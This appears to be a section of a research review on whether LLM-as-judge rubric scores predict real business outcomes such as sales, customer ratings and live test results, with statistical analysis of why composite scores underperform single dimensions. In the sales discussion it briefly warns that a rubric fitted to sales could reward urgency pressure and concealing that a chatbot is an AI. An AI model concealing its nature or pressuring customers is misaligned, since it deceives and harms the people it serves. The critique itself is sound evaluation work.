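Liang Chen and colleagues used verified purchases as the outcome in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (March 2026). They studied a Chinese matchmaking platform that sells subscriptions for 469 to 1,688 yuan to parents seeking partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60 conversations between parents and human sales staff from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions. The parent bought a subscription in 25 of these conversations.

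| Dimension | Weight in the total | Correlation with purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out needs | 20% | 0.368 |
| Pacing (when to advance or pause) | 20% | 0.354 |
| Empathy | 20% | 0.178 |
| Product accuracy | 10% | 0.156 |
| Handling objections | 15% | 0.143 |
| Brand consistency | 5% | 0.138 |
| Memory of the conversation | 10% | 0.018 |
| Weighted total | 100% | 0.272 |

Only the first two dimensions had statistically significant links with sales after correction for seven tests. The link with pacing held among conversations of equal length, where each extra point for pacing was associated with about 3.2 times the odds of a sale.

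The total score predicted sales less well than either of those dimensions alone. The researchers call it equally weighted, although its weights differ. With equal weights, the correlation was even lower, at 0.230. The researchers didn't test whether the gap between the total and the best dimension could be due to chance, and with 60 conversations it easily could be.

### How a total gets diluted

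The arithmetic shows why a total can do worse than its parts. If k dimensions have equal weights and equally variable scores, then

correlation of the total = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / √(k + k(k − 1)c),

where each r is one dimension's correlation with the outcome and c is the average correlation between dimensions. Take finding out needs and memory, and suppose they are unrelated. Their total has a correlation of (0.368 + 0.018) / √2, or 0.27. Memory makes the total vary more without adding information about sales.

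The seven correlations in the table add up to 1.355. If the dimensions were all unrelated, the equal-weight total would have a correlation of 1.355 / √7, or 0.51, which is higher than that of any one dimension. The total's actual correlation of 0.230 implies that c, the average correlation between dimensions, is roughly 0.66, though this is approximate because the published figures are rank correlations. Most of the dilution therefore seems to come from overlap. The weaker dimensions largely repeat a general impression of the conversation, which reduces the weight of anything specific to needs and pacing. A halo effect in the judge would produce this pattern, and so would salespeople who are good or bad at everything.

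The 28-point rubric has more criteria, so irrelevant ones can do more to weaken the link between its total and service outcomes. Suppose two of its fourteen criteria each have a correlation of 0.3 with resolved complaints and the other twelve have none. If all fourteen are equally variable and uncorrelated with one another, the total's correlation with resolved complaints is 0.6 / √14, or about 0.16.

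Changing the weights can help. Chen and colleagues tried six sets, and the best, which gave pacing 40% of the weight and memory none, raised the correlation to 0.351. That is still slightly below the correlation for finding out needs alone. They used the pilot to design the weights but compared the six sets on the same 60 conversations that had shown which dimensions mattered, so 0.351 is probably too high. In a fairer check, they fitted weights to three quarters of the conversations and tested them on the rest, repeating this four times. The correlation averaged 0.294 with fitted weights and 0.179 with equal weights, but each test used only 15 conversations, and the results varied widely.

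### What the sales study can support

In the sample, 42% of conversations had led to a verified sale, compared with only 0.5% of those in the platform's logs (319 of 59,316). Oversampling is a sensible way to study rare events, but it makes correlations larger. Buyers' conversations scored about 0.74 standard deviations higher for finding out the customer's needs. With buyers at 0.5%, the same difference would give a correlation of only about 0.05. The score could still help to explain why some conversations succeed, but it would be almost useless for predicting who will buy.

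Cause and effect are also unclear. A parent who already wants to buy reveals more and objects less, which makes the salesperson's questions and timing look better. If the transcript includes the purchase, the judge may also give the earlier messages higher scores. Only an experiment that changed how staff pace their conversations and then counted sales could rule out these explanations.

A sale is a doubtful measure of service. Human sales staff routinely created a sense of urgency when discussing the price. Half of the successful conversations that the researchers examined for trust showed problems after the purchase, and 43% mentioned a refund. A rubric fitted to sales could reward the pressure that led to those regrets. It could also reward concealment, since disclosing that a chatbot is an AI can reduce sales. A complaints agent usually has nothing to sell, so the weights wouldn't carry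 over even if they were right for sales.

### How the pilot misled

Before the main study, the same researchers scored 14 conversations and found, paradoxically, that the better ones seemed less likely to end in a sale. Conversations without a sale averaged 2.70 out of 5, and those with one averaged 2.48.

Ten of the 14 conversations were with an AI agent, but all three sales came from human staff. The researchers had also chosen the human conversations from completed transactions and the AI conversations for high engagement. Comparing sales with non-sales therefore mostly meant comparing people with an AI. In the full scored set, the AI scored higher than the human staff on memory (3.70 against 2.60), which raised its total, and lower on pacing (1.60 against 2.40).

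The direction reversed in the main study, which included only human staff. Conversations with a sale averaged 2.82, and those without averaged 2.46. Mixing two kinds of agent had made a weakly useful score look harmful. Similar mixing in Gao and colleagues' table may make a weak score look useful.

### Scores and real customers' ratings

Two studies compared model scores with customers' own ratings. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, had GPT-4.1 score support conversations at a consumer-goods firm. In 385 chats that customers had also rated, the correlation between the model's scores and the customers' ratings was 0.65. Their company, Dimension Labs, sells this kind of analysis.

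GPT-4.1 also scored the agent, the outcome, the product and the customer's effort separately. In chats that had every score, adding these to the overall score lowered its correlation with customers' ratings from 0.67 to 0.65. Several of the scores added little information because they were nearly interchangeable, with absolute correlations of 0.84 to 0.94. The separate scores may still help a company see what went wrong.

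Reading all 83 chats in which the model and the customer differed by at least two points showed that the model was too generous in 39 of them. In 23 of those, the assistant was fluent and polite but left the customer's task partly undone, and the 28-point rubric would also tend to overrate such chats. The model was too harsh in the other 44. In 29 of those, the customer gave a good rating even though the problem was unresolved, for example after a clear handover to staff. Customers' actual satisfaction is therefore also a different outcome from resolution.

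Only about 6% of the firm's customers left a rating, and they seem to have been happier than the rest. The model's average satisfaction score was 3.62 for their conversations and 2.91 for the others. A judge that works on rated conversations may do worse on the less happy, unrated majority, where nobody has checked its scores.

*What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.47, across 3,911 rated support conversations. The model agreed with customers 91% of the time about whether a conversation was favourable, no better than always guessing "favourable". It identified only 31% of the conversations that customers rated poorly.

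### Do better scores predict better live results?

The best evidence from customer service comes from Nubank. Gupta and colleagues compared successive versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Versions with fewer judged failures scored higher when customers were asked how likely they were to recommend the service. The two most improved versions cut judged failures by 20 to 25 percentage points and raised the recommendation score by 37 points. Another version barely changed either measure. The share of customers who needed no human help also rose.

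The researchers call the correlation strong but give no coefficient in the text. They had used judge scores to drop unpromising versions of the chatbot, so the data provide little evidence of how customers would have reacted to low-scoring ones. Later versions also gained new abilities, such as reissuing a card. These abilities would please customers and reduce the number of failures the judges found, even if the judges' other criteria had no bearing on customer satisfaction.

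The size of a gain in score didn't predict the size of the gain for customers across Nubank's products. For debt management, judged failures fell by only 3.5 points and the customer measure rose by 40. For credit limits, failures fell by about 15 points on one criterion and 11 on another, but the customer measure rose by only 4.5. Individual criteria could also be misleading. The GPT-5 version of the card agent was wordier than the GPT-4.1 version and failed the conciseness check more often, but it did better with customers. On repeat contact, Gupta and colleagues mention only that the debt agent's return rate improved.

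Evidence from outside customer service is mixed. *A/B Agent* (2026) compared a model's scores for business strategies with the results of live tests. Scores on all five dimensions correlated positively with the results, but correctness alone (0.742) again correlated more strongly than the overall score (0.668). In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a model trained on real user reactions predicted how often users would give a "love" reaction to ten new chatbot versions, with a correlation of 0.95. Unlike a hand-written rubric, that model was trained to predict the same outcome the test measured. The researchers warn that some other user signals were harder to predict.

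Other studies found little evidence that higher scores predict better live results. Schultzberg applied the method to 183 tests of news headlines, in which a judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. After correction for noise, changes in that score explained only about 2% of the variation in how headline changes affected clicks. The measurements were precise, but a clear headline does not necessarily tempt readers to click. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compared offline scores with live results for 20 versions of a programming assistant. None of the links it shows was significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and one changed direction between two phases of the project. Twenty versions are enough to detect only a fairly strong link, and Gao and colleagues' table has half as many agents.
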